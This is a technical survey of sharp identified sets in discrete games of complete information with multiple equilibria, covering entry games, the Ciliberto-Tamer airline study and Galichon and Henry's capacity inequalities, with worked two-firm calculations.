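# Sharp identified sets for pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in discrete games, compared with other set-identification methods

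## Entry games, multiple equilibria and the meaning of a sharp identified set

In a discrete game of complete information, players choose from finitely many actions and know all the payoffs, but the researcher does not know the payoffs. Economists use such games to infer payoffs from behaviour. They observe which actions firms or people took, assume that the actions formed an equilibrium, and ask which payoffs could have led to it. In the standard example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market, and each earns less if the other enters too. Economists often apply this model to airlines choosing routes, but Bjorn and Vuong used the same structure in 1984 for a husband and wife who each decide whether to take paid work.

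A game often has several equilibria, and economic theory rarely determines which one the players will reach. Many different payoff values may then fit the same data. Researchers who study set identification try to determine exactly which values fit.

### The entry game

For each market, the researcher observes which firms entered and some characteristics x of the market and the firms, but not profits. In an airline example from de Paula (2012), *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, x might include the population and income at the two ends of a route and the distance from each end to the airline's nearest hub. With enough markets, the researcher knows how often each of the four outcomes (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) occurs at a given x, where 1 means entry and firm 1 is listed first. When studying identification, researchers treat these shares as known exactly and leave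 sampling error for later.

Firm j's payoff is

y_j(x_jβ_j + θ_j y_-j + ε_j),

where y_j is the firm's own action and y_-j is the rival's. A firm that stays out earns zero. The parameter β_j measures how the characteristics matter, and θ_j, which is negative, is the profit that firm j loses when the rival comes in. The payoff shock ε_j is the part of the payoff that both firms see and the researcher does not, such as an unusually cheap lease. Complete information is a strong assumption. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, motivates it by supposing that the industry has settled into a long-run equilibrium in which firms know their own and their rivals' profit functions in detail. The simplest version of the game drops the characteristics, so that the payoff is y_j(θ_j y_-j + ε_j), and draws the two shocks independently from the standard normal distribution.

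A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is one action for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Take θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 and suppose both shocks equal 0.5. A firm alone in the market earns 0.5, and two firms together lose 0.5 each. Firm 1 entering alone is an equilibrium, because firm 2 would lose 0.5 by entering and firm 1 would give up 0.5 by leaving. Firm 2 entering alone is an equilibrium for the same reason. The multiplicity region is the set of shock values at which the game has more than one equilibrium. Here it is the square in which both shocks lie between 0 and 1, and about 12 per cent of markets fall into it.

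The outcome in those markets depends on an unknown selection rule, which determines the equilibrium the players reach when there are several. The choice might be effectively random, the firm with the higher shock might move faster, or local custom might favour an incumbent. The rule may depend on the payoff shocks, which the researcher cannot observe.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, which requires each parameter value to give every possible outcome a single probability. At θ_1 = θ_2 = −1, the outcome (1,0) has no single probability. Firm 1 is alone in 30 per cent of all markets if firm 2 wins every contested market, and in 42 per cent if firm 1 wins them all. Every share in between is possible under some selection rule. Kline, Pakes and Tamer (2021) explain in *Moment Inequalities and Partial Identification in Industrial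 Organization* that such a model yields a set of possible distributions for each parameter value, so the researcher has no standard likelihood to use.

Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, called models of this kind incomplete and distinguished them from incoherent ones, in which some shock values have no admissible outcome. When both θ's are negative, a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists, so the entry game is incomplete but not incoherent. Older work on simultaneous discrete choices required a unique outcome for every shock value. This requirement forces θ_1θ_2 = 0, as Molinari recounts, so at least one firm's payoff cannot depend on whether the other enters, which assumes away part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

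### Sharp sets and outer sets

Write θ for the whole list of unknown parameters, G_θ(x, ε) for the set of pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and s(y | x, ε) for the probability with which the selection rule picks outcome y. The rule must give zero probability to any outcome outside G_θ(x, ε), and its probabilities must add up to one. Nothing else restricts it. The sharp identified set is the collection of all θ for which some such rule satisfies

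P(y | x) = ∫ s(y | x, ε) dF(ε) for every outcome y and every x,

where P is the observed distribution of outcomes and F the distribution of the shocks. Every θ in the set could have generated the data exactly, so more data from the same population would not shrink it. Since one θ has to work at every x, characteristics that vary widely tend to leave fewer survivors.

An outer set contains the sharp identified set and may also contain values that the full model rules out. Researchers usually get one by using only some of the model's implications. Suppose that the true values are θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 and that, when either firm could enter alone in equilibrium, a fair coin decides which one does. Both firms then enter in 2.5 per cent of markets, and each is alone in about 36 per cent. When (1,1) is an equilibrium, it is the only one, so its share must equal Φ(θ_1)Φ(θ_2), where Φ is the standard normal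 distribution function. A researcher who uses only this equation gets a curve of pairs (θ_1, θ_2), which is an outer set that includes (−1.6, −0.1). At that pair, however, firm 1's entry would rarely keep firm 2 out, so firm 1 could be alone in at most 27 per cent of markets under any selection rule. The pair is therefore outside the sharp set, because the observed share is about 36 per cent.

The outer set gives less precise predictions than the sharp set because it does not rule out that competition barely affects firm 2. Any forecast of how firm 2 would respond to a subsidy for firm 1 has to allow for that possibility.

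Outer sets are still popular because they are easier to justify. Kline and colleagues explain that justifying an outer set only requires showing that the excluded values contradict some part of the model, while proving a set sharp also requires showing that every remaining value is compatible with all the assumptions and the data. In a game, this means showing that a suitable selection rule exists for each remaining value.

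Searching for such a rule is the hard part, because the rule is a function. In the two-firm game, it gives the probability that firm 1 gets the market at each point of a square, and this probability may vary with x. No finite list of numbers describes all the possible rules, so Molinari treats the rule as an infinite-dimensional nuisance parameter. The data do not identify it either. When θ_1 = θ_2, for example, a coin toss and the rule "the firm with the larger shock enters" give identical outcome shares. The methods of Galichon and Henry and of Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari are attractive mainly because they establish whether a suitable rule exists without searching through the candidates. *An Adversarial Approach for Models with a Linear-in-Measures Representation* (2026) handles the rule more explicitly. In the entry game with mixed strategies allowed, it adds a selector with three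 possible values to the two shocks. An unrestricted selector reproduces the sharp set of Beresteanu and coauthors. A researcher willing to assume a little more, such as that selection is independent of the shocks, can add this as a linear constraint.

The second reason to care about sharpness is that the model may be wrong. If no θ fits the data, the sharp set is empty and the researcher learns that the model is wrong, but an outer set can be non-empty and hide this. Kédagni, Li and Mourifié (2020), in *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models*, show how misleading outer sets can then be, starting from a model in which a parameter must lie between two averages in every group of observations. Suppose the limits are 3 and 4 in one group and 1 and 2 in another group of the same size. No number satisfies both, so the data refute the model. A researcher who uses only the first group reports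 the interval from 3 to 4, and one who uses only the second reports 1 to 2. Averaging across the groups can be even more misleading. Weights of 75 and 25 per cent give limits of 2.5 and 3.5, and the reversed weights give 1.5 and 2.5, so a researcher who imposes both pairs of limits gets exactly 2.5. This seemingly precise answer comes entirely from the choice of weights, and other weights could give any other value between 2 and 3.

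Kédagni and colleagues extend the result to a class of models that includes those described by Artstein's inequalities, the type of condition that characterises the sharp set in games with pure-strategy equilibria. They also identify models in which such contradictions cannot arise, and if the model is right, an outer set is merely conservative. Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, accepts the warning but still builds an outer set, labelled as such, because it is fast to compute and can narrow the slower search for the sharp set. That use seems reasonable, but treating a small outer set as evidence of a small sharp set is much riskier.

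### How earlier work obtained a single answer

Before set identification became common, economists looked for assumptions under which only one parameter value fits the data, a property called point identification.

In their 1990 study of car retailing, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss modelled how many firms enter, ignoring which ones. In the two-firm game, every equilibrium at a given shock value has the same number of entrants, so the probabilities of zero, one and two entrants do not depend on the selection rule, and the count has an ordinary likelihood. Berry (1992), in *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry*, applied the idea to city-pair routes and found that profits fall rapidly as more airlines enter. The method requires that entry hurts rivals, that players use pure strategies and that firms do not differ too much. If a market could hold either one large chain or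 two small ones, the number of entrants would differ between equilibria. De Paula adds that one can sometimes pool other outcomes instead, for example (0,0) with (1,1) when firms gain from each other's presence, but Bresnahan and Reiss showed that in a wide class of games the pooled outcomes include every possible outcome, so the researcher learns nothing from them. Even when the number of entrants is the same in every equilibrium, using only the count discards information. In the game without characteristics, it yields only the product Φ(θ_1)Φ(θ_2), the same curve as before.

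Tamer's 2003 paper obtained a single answer in another way, using characteristics with large support, meaning that they take values over a very wide range. In the version de Paula presents, a characteristic affects only one firm's profit and can take any real value whatever the other characteristics are. The shocks are independent of the characteristics and have a known distribution, and no characteristic is a linear combination of the others. At extreme values of the special characteristic, its firm enters, or stays out, regardless of what the rival does. The rival then faces a one-person decision, so its payoffs can be inferred from how often it enters. Real data seldom reach such extremes, though they can come close. Distance strongly deters Southwest Airlines and has a mildly positive effect on the traditional carriers, so long routes show how the traditional carriers behave when Southwest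 is almost certainly absent. Because the argument relies on a small share of unusual markets, estimates based on it converge slowly as the sample grows. If the characteristic's range is too narrow, the payoffs are identified only up to a set, which shrinks as the range widens.

The remaining option is to estimate the selection rule along with the payoffs. Bjorn and Vuong had already given each equilibrium a constant probability. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, let the probability depend, through a logit formula, on features of the equilibrium: whether it is in pure strategies, whether it maximises joint profits, and whether another equilibrium is better for every player. They assume that the payoff shocks have a known distribution. For identification they rely either on large support or on characteristics that affect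 only one player's payoff. They also assume that the rule depends only on payoffs, is unaffected by the scale of payoffs and, in the second case, works through a limited number of summary statistics. De Paula points out that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for identifying the rule. The estimation also requires computing all equilibria of the game, which could take 20 minutes for a single game with five players and two actions. In an application to contractors bidding for highway work in California, they found that firms were more likely to play an equilibrium that maximised joint profits or used mixed strategies, and less likely to play one that another equilibrium dominated.

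Their main argument for this work is that a researcher without a selection rule cannot simulate the game, and so cannot forecast what a new policy would do. This is a fair complaint about set identification, but the forecast also requires the rule to stay the same under the new policy. De Paula quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson as saying that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it and so play it, and a policy change could easily do that. A wrong formula for the rule also distorts the payoff estimates. Molinari cites results in Berry's paper as an example of how much the choice of rule can matter. Berry tried one version in which incumbents move first and another in which the most profitable firm does.

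### Several equilibria do not by themselves prevent identification

Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, stressed that multiplicity may or may not rule out point identification. In the game without characteristics, if the two firms are alike, so that θ_1 = θ_2 = θ, both enter with probability Φ(θ)². If the researcher sees two entrants in 2.5 per cent of markets, θ must therefore be −1, even though there are still two equilibria in about 12 per cent of markets and the selection rule is unknown.

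De Paula notes that multiple equilibria can even help, since switching between them adds variation to the data. Tamer's 2003 paper reported a more efficient estimator that exploits this multiplicity. *Corrigendum on Incomplete Bivariate Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2004) corrected a variance formula in that paper, and de Paula warns that the error may undo the efficiency claim.

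Conversely, a known selection rule does not guarantee identification. Bajari and colleagues consider a game with two players and two actions and put no restriction on how payoffs vary with x. At each x there are four unknown payoffs, even after setting each player's payoff from one action to zero. The four outcome shares sum to one, so they supply only three equations, which is too few to determine the payoffs even when the selection rule is known.

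## Two firms, pure strategies: the identified set computed by hand

The entry game without characteristics has three unknowns. Two are the payoff parameters θ_1 and θ_2, and the third, which comes from the selection rule, is the share of contested markets that go to firm 1. The four outcome shares supply three equations, but the share of empty markets is the same at every θ, so only two of the equations help to determine the unknowns. The values of θ that solve them form a curve, which can be computed by hand using only a table of the normal distribution.

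### The five regions

Firm j's decision depends on where its payoff shock ε_j lies relative to 0 and −θ_j. If ε_j is below 0, the firm would lose money even as a monopolist, so it stays out. If ε_j is between 0 and −θ_j, it enters only if its rival stays out. If ε_j is above −θ_j, it would make money even against a rival, so it enters. These three cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 − a_j and a_j, where a_j = Φ(θ_j).

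Each firm has three cases, so there are nine combinations. The shocks are independent, so the probability of each combination is the product of the two firms' case probabilities. Grouping the combinations that have the same equilibria gives five regions. The *Supplemental to “Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions”* (Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari, 2011) maps these regions for the same game.

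| Equilibria | Shocks | Probability | At θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) only | both below 0 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| (1,0) only | ε_1 above 0 and ε_2 below 0, or ε_1 above −θ_1 and ε_2 between 0 and −θ_2 | 1/4 + a_1(1/2 − a_2) | 0.304 |
| (0,1) only | the same with the firms exchanged | 1/4 + a_2(1/2 − a_1) | 0.304 |
| (1,1) only | ε_1 above −θ_1 and ε_2 above −θ_2 | a_1a_2 | 0.025 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | ε_1 between 0 and −θ_1 and ε_2 between 0 and −θ_2 | (1/2 − a_1)(1/2 − a_2) | 0.117 |

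When (0,0) or (1,1) is an equilibrium, it is the only one. If (0,0) is an equilibrium, both shocks are below 0 and neither firm would enter whatever the other did. If (1,1) is an equilibrium, both firms would enter whatever the other did. Only (1,0) and (0,1) can both be equilibria at the same shock values, which make up the multiplicity region.

With θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 and a fair coin choosing the equilibrium in the contested markets, the share of (1,0) is 0.304 + 0.117/2 ≈ 0.362, and (0,1) has the same share. The researcher observes the shares (0.250, 0.362, 0.362, 0.025) for the outcomes (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

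### From the data to the curve

The share of empty markets is 1/4 at every θ, so it carries no information here. (With characteristics in the game it would help to reveal the β's.) The share of markets with two entrants is more useful, because it fixes the product of Φ(θ_1) and Φ(θ_2):

P(1,1) = Φ(θ_1)Φ(θ_2) = 0.0252.

On its own, this equation leaves a long curve from (−1.64, 0) to (0, −1.64). The markets with one entrant cut off both ends. Firm 1 can be alone in equilibrium only if ε_1 is above 0 and ε_2 is below −θ_2, and the same holds for firm 2 with the roles exchanged, so

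P(1,0) ≤ (1 − Φ(θ_2))/2 and P(0,1) ≤ (1 − Φ(θ_1))/2.

With 0.362 on the left, neither Φ(θ_1) nor Φ(θ_2) can exceed 0.275, so neither θ can be above −0.60. Firm 1 has a positive shock in only half of all markets yet is alone in 36 per cent of them, so firm 2 must often be unable to make money against it. When Φ(θ_2) is at its limit of 0.275, the equation for (1,1) gives Φ(θ_1) ≈ 0.0915, so θ_1 is −1.33. The surviving part of the curve runs from (−1.33, −0.60) through the truth at (−1, −1) to (−0.60, −1.33).

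This piece of curve is the sharp identified set if, at each of its points, some selection rule reproduces the data. The shares of (0,0) and (1,1) already match. The other 72.5 per cent of markets have one entrant, and the selection rule affects only how they divide between the two firms. As firm 1's share of the contested markets rises from zero to one, P(1,0) rises continuously from the probability that (1,0) is the only equilibrium to the probability that it is an equilibrium at all. If 0.362 lies between these limits, some fixed probability of selecting firm 1 in the contested markets produces it.

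The coin's bias changes along the curve. At (−1, −1) the coin is fair. At (−1.2, −0.78) firm 1 has to win about 74 per cent of the contested markets, and at (−1.33, −0.60) it has to win all of them. When competition hurts firm 1 more than its rival, a fair coin would leave firm 1 alone in the market less often, so it has to win more than half of the contested markets to match the equal shares in the data.

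The researcher therefore learns that competition hurts both firms, with each θ between −1.33 and −0.60, but not which firm it hurts more. An assumption about the selection rule would settle this. If the researcher knew the coin was fair, only (−1, −1) would remain.

The shape of the identified set depends on the true selection rule, which the researcher does not observe. If θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 as before but firm 1 wins every contested market, the shares become (0.250, 0.421, 0.304, 0.025), and the same steps give a curve from the true value, (−1, −1), to (−0.27, −1.52). The shares are also perfectly consistent with firm 1 being alone so often because competition barely affects it, which is false here.

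Both curves are short partly because the example assumes that the researcher knows what each firm would earn on average as a monopolist and that the shocks are independent. Chen, Christensen and Tamer (2015), in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets*, drop both assumptions. They add an unknown constant to each firm's profit and let the correlation between the shocks be anything from 0 to 1. They also treat the selection rule as a single unknown probability, which loses no generality in this game because a coin flip with the right probability can reproduce the shares from any selection rule. That makes six unknowns for three free shares. In their simulation, the true effect of competition is −0.5 for each firm, and its identified set stretches from about −1.42 to 0. With one set of market conditions and an unknown correlation, the data therefore cannot rule out that competition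 has no effect on a given firm. The correlation and the selection probability could each take any value from 0 to 1.

### The bounds of Andrews, Berry and Jia and of Ciliberto and Tamer

Larger games have too many regions to map by hand, and economists have mostly relied on simpler inequalities. Two groups independently developed the best-known ones in the early 2000s.

Andrews, Berry and Jia (2004), in *Confidence Regions for Parameters in Discrete Games with Multiple Equilibria*, start from the fact that if players are seen to choose an outcome, it must have been an equilibrium. The share of an outcome therefore cannot exceed the probability that it is an equilibrium:

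P(y | x) ≤ Pr(y is an equilibrium at x) for every outcome y and every x.

In the worked example this gives the two upper bounds on (1,0) and (0,1), a bound on (0,0) that always holds, and Φ(θ_1)Φ(θ_2) ≥ 0.0252. The model implies that the last of these holds with equality. The values that satisfy all four bounds fill a two-dimensional area with corners at (−1.33, −0.60), (−0.60, −0.60) and (−0.60, −1.33), but the sharp set is only the area's curved edge. For example, the point (−0.8, −0.8) lies inside the area. At this point the model predicts that both firms enter as the only equilibrium in 4.5 per cent of markets, but both actually enter in only 2.5 per cent. The bounds do not exclude this point because they only stop the model from predicting an outcome too rarely, not too often.

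In the two-firm illustration by Andrews and colleagues, the firms are alike; a monopolist is profitable with probability 0.65 and a duopolist with probability 0.40. The pairs of probabilities that satisfy their inequalities form a roughly triangular area with the true point at one corner, ranging from 0.598 to 0.650 for the monopolist and from 0.400 to 0.448 for the duopolist. They note that treating the conditions for (0,0) and (1,1) as equations would leave only the true point, but they ignore this for exposition because it does not carry over to more complicated models. Beresteanu and colleagues accordingly describe the area as the result of applying the method literally.

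The argument for using upper bounds alone is mostly practical. To find the probability that an outcome is an equilibrium, the researcher only has to check that each firm's choice is optimal given the others' choices. With profits of the usual form, this is the probability that each shock falls on one side of a cut-off, which is easy to compute. Finding the probability that an outcome is the only equilibrium also requires examining all the other outcomes. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers can weaken the conditions further, for example by using only one firm's optimality condition when data on its rivals are missing.

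Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, add the bound from below:

Pr(y is the only equilibrium at x) ≤ P(y | x) ≤ Pr(y is an equilibrium at x).

The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds allow the selection rule to assign an outcome anywhere from none to all of the shock values at which it is one of several equilibria. The outcomes (0,0) and (1,1) are never among several equilibria, so their lower and upper bounds coincide, which reproduces the equation for (1,1). For (1,0) the bounds are 1/4 + a_1(1/2 − a_2) and (1 − a_2)/2. Once the equation for (1,1) holds, the lower bound on (1,0) imposes the same restriction as the upper bound on (0,1), because any shock values at which both are equilibria go to (0,1) if they are not assigned to (1,0). The bounds therefore give exactly the curve from (−1.33, −0.60) to (−0.60, −1.33).

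### Why five inequalities are enough

In principle, matching the outcomes one at a time might not be enough. The general condition for sharpness, which Galichon and Henry's theorem supplies, concerns every set of outcomes: its total share must not exceed its capacity, the probability that at least one outcome in it is an equilibrium. Four outcomes form sixteen sets, two of which (the empty set and the set of all four) are trivial. Most of the remaining fourteen add nothing. The set containing (0,0) and (1,0) is an example. These two outcomes are never equilibria at the same shock values, so the capacity of the pair is the sum of their separate capacities, and the inequality for the pair follows from adding up the other two. The same applies to every set that mixes (0,0) or (1,1) with something else. Five inequalities are left:

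P(0,0) ≤ 1/4

P(1,1) ≤ a_1a_2

P(1,0) ≤ (1 − a_2)/2

P(0,1) ≤ (1 − a_1)/2

P(1,0) + P(0,1) ≤ 3/4 − a_1a_2

The capacity of the pair in the last line is less than the sum of the separate capacities of (1,0) and (0,1), because that sum counts the multiplicity region twice. Andrews and colleagues use only the first four lines. Since the shares add up to one, the last line is equivalent to P(0,0) + P(1,1) ≥ 1/4 + a_1a_2, which forces the first two lines to hold with equality. This inequality accounts for the whole difference between the area and the curve.

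Corollary D.4 in the supplement of Beresteanu and colleagues states when the Ciliberto-Tamer bounds are sharp. Suppose the shock values split into two parts. In the first, the game always has a single equilibrium. In the second, it may have several, but at most two outcomes occur, and neither occurs in the first part. The lower and upper bounds on single outcomes then imply all the other inequalities. In the two-firm game, (0,0) and (1,1) occur in the first part, and (1,0) and (0,1) in the second. The condition is restrictive, and Molinari notes that with more players or actions the same bounds generally give only an outer set.

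### Competition between airlines

Ciliberto and Tamer devised their bounds to study which airlines serve which routes in the United States. As in the worked game, they wanted to let each firm affect its rivals differently without assuming anything about how an equilibrium is selected.

Their data come from the second quarter of 2001 and cover 2,742 markets, where a market is a pair of airports, regardless of the direction of travel or any stops on the way. The airports are in large metropolitan areas, the 100 largest according to the article and the 50 largest according to the supplement. The players are American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized national carriers, and a group of the small low-cost carriers. Each group counts as one player. Six players can produce 64 outcomes. Market size alone does not explain these outcomes well, since 42 per cent of the large markets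 had a single carrier, compared with 21 per cent of the small ones.

A carrier's profit depends on the market's population, income and geography, on the carrier's airport presence (the share of the routes from the two airports that it already serves), and on a proxy for its cost (the extra distance a passenger would have to fly through its nearest hub). Cost affects only the carrier's own profit, as does airport presence in the simpler versions of the model. Variables that affect only one carrier's profit help narrow the identified set.

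With six players, the bounds can't be written down by hand, so Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) simulate them, as they describe in their *Supplement to “Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets”*. For each draw of payoff shocks in a market, they check which of the 64 outcomes are equilibria. Each equilibrium outcome adds one to its upper count, and if it is the only equilibrium, it also adds one to its lower count. Dividing the counts by the number of draws gives the two bounds, and the estimation looks for parameter values that keep the observed shares as close as possible to the range between them. Using 20 or 100 draws per market gave nearly the same results, but the search sometimes settled on a second solution in which airlines gained from each other's presence. That solution disappeared with 5,000 draws. Some shocks could have left the game without a pure-strategy equilibrium,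 but this never happened in their data.

These bounds define an outer set, which Ciliberto and Tamer accept because a sharp analysis would have required searching over selection rules. They report one interval per parameter. The intervals are the sides of the smallest box that contains the 95 per cent confidence region, so not every combination of values within them is compatible with the data. In the two-firm example, reporting the sharp set this way would give an interval from −1.33 to −0.60 for each parameter, although the set is only a curve inside the square that these intervals form.

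The main finding is that airlines differ in how much they affect their competitors. The estimates are scaled by the spread of the payoff shocks, so comparisons between them matter more than their size. If every airline has the same effect on its rivals, as in Berry's model, the estimate is between −14.2 and −10.6. If the effects may differ, the estimate is between −10.9 and −8.8 for American and between −19.6 and −14.6 for the small low-cost carriers. All six estimated effects are negative, although Ciliberto and Tamer did not impose a sign. Large airlines also seem to hurt small low-cost carriers (−20.9 to −14.3) more than they hurt each other (−9.1 to −8.4). When an airline's effect can depend on its airport presence, rivals are less likely to enter against an airline that already serves many routes from the same airports.

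These differences matter for method as well as for antitrust. Once the effects vary by airline, 52 per cent of markets have equilibria with different numbers of entrants, so counting entrants no longer works. The assumption of equal effects also seems to distort the other estimates. When Ciliberto and Tamer drop it, the effect of a route's length on profit falls from between 4.4 and 7.0 to between 0.1 and 1.0. With or without equal effects, the observed outcome is among the predicted equilibria in only about a third of markets. Even this test is generous, because a model with more equilibria is more likely to include the observed outcome.

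Ciliberto and Tamer use their estimates to compute how much one airline's entry can lower the probability that another serves a market. Delta's entry can lower this probability by as much as 33 per cent for American, but by only about 3 per cent for the small low-cost carriers. Part of the difference may arise because the small carriers serve only 16 per cent of the markets to begin with.

They also simulate the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Love Field, the smaller of the two large airports in Dallas. Without a selection rule, the model usually gives only bounds on a forecast, the weakness that Bajari and colleagues had stressed. The exception is an empty market. When competition hurts every airline, an empty market can only be a unique equilibrium, just as (0,0) is in the two-firm game, so the model gives it a single probability at each parameter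 value. Across the confidence region, repeal lowers the share of the 93 Love Field routes without any service by 62 to 65 per cent. For individual airlines, Ciliberto and Tamer can report only how much the upper bounds rise, which is about 47 per cent for Southwest and 46 per cent for American. For the small low-cost carriers, the figure changes from 38 to 85 per cent in a version of the model with independent shocks, so that forecast is unreliable.

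Ciliberto and Tamer worry that the method may overstate the effects of repeal, because the model takes each airline's network as given and a change of this size might lead airlines to redesign their networks. When they leave out airport presence, the variable most exposed to this objection, they estimate a similar fall in unserved routes, of 57 to 63 per cent. They also found that after a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop service from Love Field to 43 cities beyond the old limits, which at least agrees with the direction of the forecast.

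Ciliberto and Tamer's procedure has another weakness, which they state in the supplement. It keeps the parameter values that fit nearly as well as the best-fitting one, so the confidence region is never empty, even if no parameter value fits. They assume that the model is correct, and the region cannot be used to detect that it is not.

The model also leaves out prices, since it covers only the decision to serve a route. In the slides *Mkt Structure and Competition*, Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2016) outline an extension in which airlines set fares after entering, and use it to simulate a merger between USAir and American. The full study appeared as Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer (2021), *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*.

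## Galichon and Henry's characterisation, starting from Jovanovic's game

Ciliberto and Tamer accepted an outer set because a sharp analysis seemed to require a search over selection rules. Galichon and Henry (2011), in *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria*, showed that the search is unnecessary when players use pure strategies, because a parameter value could have produced the data exactly when it satisfies a list of inequalities that contain no selection rule. They had circulated the result since 2006, and they introduce it with a small game that Jovanovic proposed in 1989.

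### Jovanovic's game

Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters pays a cost, but it receives θ only if the other firm enters too. The two costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both firms know both costs, but the researcher knows only their distribution. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and is positive, so the firms gain from each other's presence, unlike those in the entry game.

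A firm that enters alone pays its cost and receives nothing, so (0,0) is an equilibrium at every pair of costs, and a firm never enters alone in equilibrium. If both firms enter, each earns θ minus its cost, so (1,1) is an equilibrium when both costs are at most θ, which happens with probability θ².

The capacity of a set of outcomes is the probability that at least one of them is an equilibrium. It is 1 for (0,0) and θ² for (1,1). As in the entry game, the region with multiple equilibria counts twice, so the two capacities add up to 1 + θ², whereas ordinary probabilities would add up to 1.

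Suppose that both firms enter in a share p of markets and neither enters in the rest. Firms can only play (1,1) where it is an equilibrium, so p ≤ θ², or θ ≥ √p. The corresponding condition for (0,0) is 1 − p ≤ 1, which always holds. Conversely, if θ ≥ √p, a selection rule that picks (1,1) with probability p/θ² wherever it is an equilibrium reproduces the data. The sharp identified set therefore runs from √p to 1.

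With p = 0.25, θ can be anything from 0.5 to 1. At θ = 0.5, joint entry is an equilibrium in exactly a quarter of markets, and both firms must enter in all of them. At θ = 1, it is an equilibrium in every market, and both firms enter in a quarter of them. Joint entry that is rarely profitable therefore produces the same data as joint entry that is profitable but on which the firms often fail to coordinate. The upper limit of 1 comes from the assumption about θ, not from the data, because (0,0) is always an equilibrium and so even a large θ is consistent with little entry. If firms entered alone in some share of markets, no θ would fit, because those outcomes have capacity zero.

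In this game, the upper bounds on single outcomes that Andrews and colleagues use already give the sharp set. Ekeland, Galichon and Henry (2010), in *Optimal transportation and the falsifiability of incompletely specified economic models*, describe a larger game for which the same is true. A, B and C each decide whether to smoke. B is friends with A and C, who are not friends with each other. Smoking has a personal cost and brings a benefit of 1 for each friend who also smokes. Nobody smoking is always an equilibrium, and depending on the costs there may be one more, in which A and B smoke, B and C smoke, or all three do. Unlike (1,0) and (0,1) in the entry game, no two of these three outcomes are equilibria at the same costs, so their capacities add up and inequalities for groups of outcomes impose no further restrictions.

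### The theorem

For a general game, write G_θ(x, ε) for the set of equilibria, as before. The capacity of a set A of outcomes is

L_θ(A | x) = Pr(G_θ(x, ε) contains at least one outcome in A).

Galichon and Henry interpret this function as the model's generalised likelihood. It is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the set of all outcomes, and it never falls when A grows. Its core consists of the probability distributions that give no set of outcomes more probability than its capacity. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where a division of a joint cost among a group is in the core if no subgroup pays more than it would on its own.

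Their Theorem 1 states that θ is in the sharp identified set exactly when the observed distribution of outcomes lies in the core:

P(A | x) ≤ L_θ(A | x) for every set A of outcomes and every x.

The left side comes from the data and the right side from the model at θ. The selection rule has disappeared.

Ciliberto and Tamer's method imposes the theorem's inequalities only on sets with one outcome and sets with all but one. Their lower bound on an outcome's share gives the all-but-one case, because it is the same as requiring the combined share of all the other outcomes to be at most their capacity. The theorem also covers sets of every size in between.

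One direction of the theorem, that every θ in the identified set satisfies the inequalities, has a short proof. If θ is in the identified set, some selection rule reproduces the data. That rule always selects an equilibrium, so whenever the outcome is in a set A, the set of equilibria contains at least one member of A. For every A, the probability of an outcome in A is therefore no larger than the probability that the set of equilibria contains a member of A, which is the theorem's inequality.

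### Why the inequalities are enough

The converse is harder because it requires constructing a selection rule from the inequalities alone. For a game with finitely many outcomes, this is a transport problem. For fixed θ and x, let q_u be the probability of a shock whose set of equilibria is u. The two-firm entry game has five such sets, one for each of the regions worked out earlier. A selection rule divides each q_u among the outcomes in u, and it reproduces the data if the amounts assigned to each outcome y add up to P(y). Such a rule therefore exists if one can transport probability from equilibrium sets to outcomes, moving it only from a set to its own members, with each y receiving exactly P(y). At any shock value with equilibrium set u, the rule then selects y with probability equal to the amount moved from u to y, divided by q_u.

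Hall's marriage theorem gives the intuition. Suppose there are 1,000 markets and 1,000 cards. Each card names an outcome, and the outcomes appear in the same proportions as in the data. A card fits a market if it names one of that market's equilibria. Philip Hall proved in 1935 that every market can be given its own fitting card if and only if, for every group of markets, the number of cards that fit at least one of them is at least the size of the group.

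The condition has to cover groups of market types, because each type can satisfy it alone when the group does not. Henry, Méango and Queyranne (2015), in *Combinatorial approach to inference in partially identified incomplete structural models*, give an example in which some markets have a single equilibrium, and others have that equilibrium and two more. For each type alone, the outcomes that are equilibria occur exactly as often as the type does. But the two types share an equilibrium, so the outcomes that are equilibria for either type occur less often than the two types combined.

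Probabilities need not come in thousandths, so Henry and colleagues prove the result with the max-flow–min-cut theorem, a standard tool of operations research. Imagine a network of pipes:

- from a source to each equilibrium set u, a pipe of width q_u;
- from each u to every outcome in u, a pipe of unlimited width;
- from each outcome y to a sink, a pipe of width P(y).

A flow of 1 from source to sink is the shipping plan needed for the proof. By the max-flow–min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total width of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink. It remains to show that every cut has a total width of at least 1.

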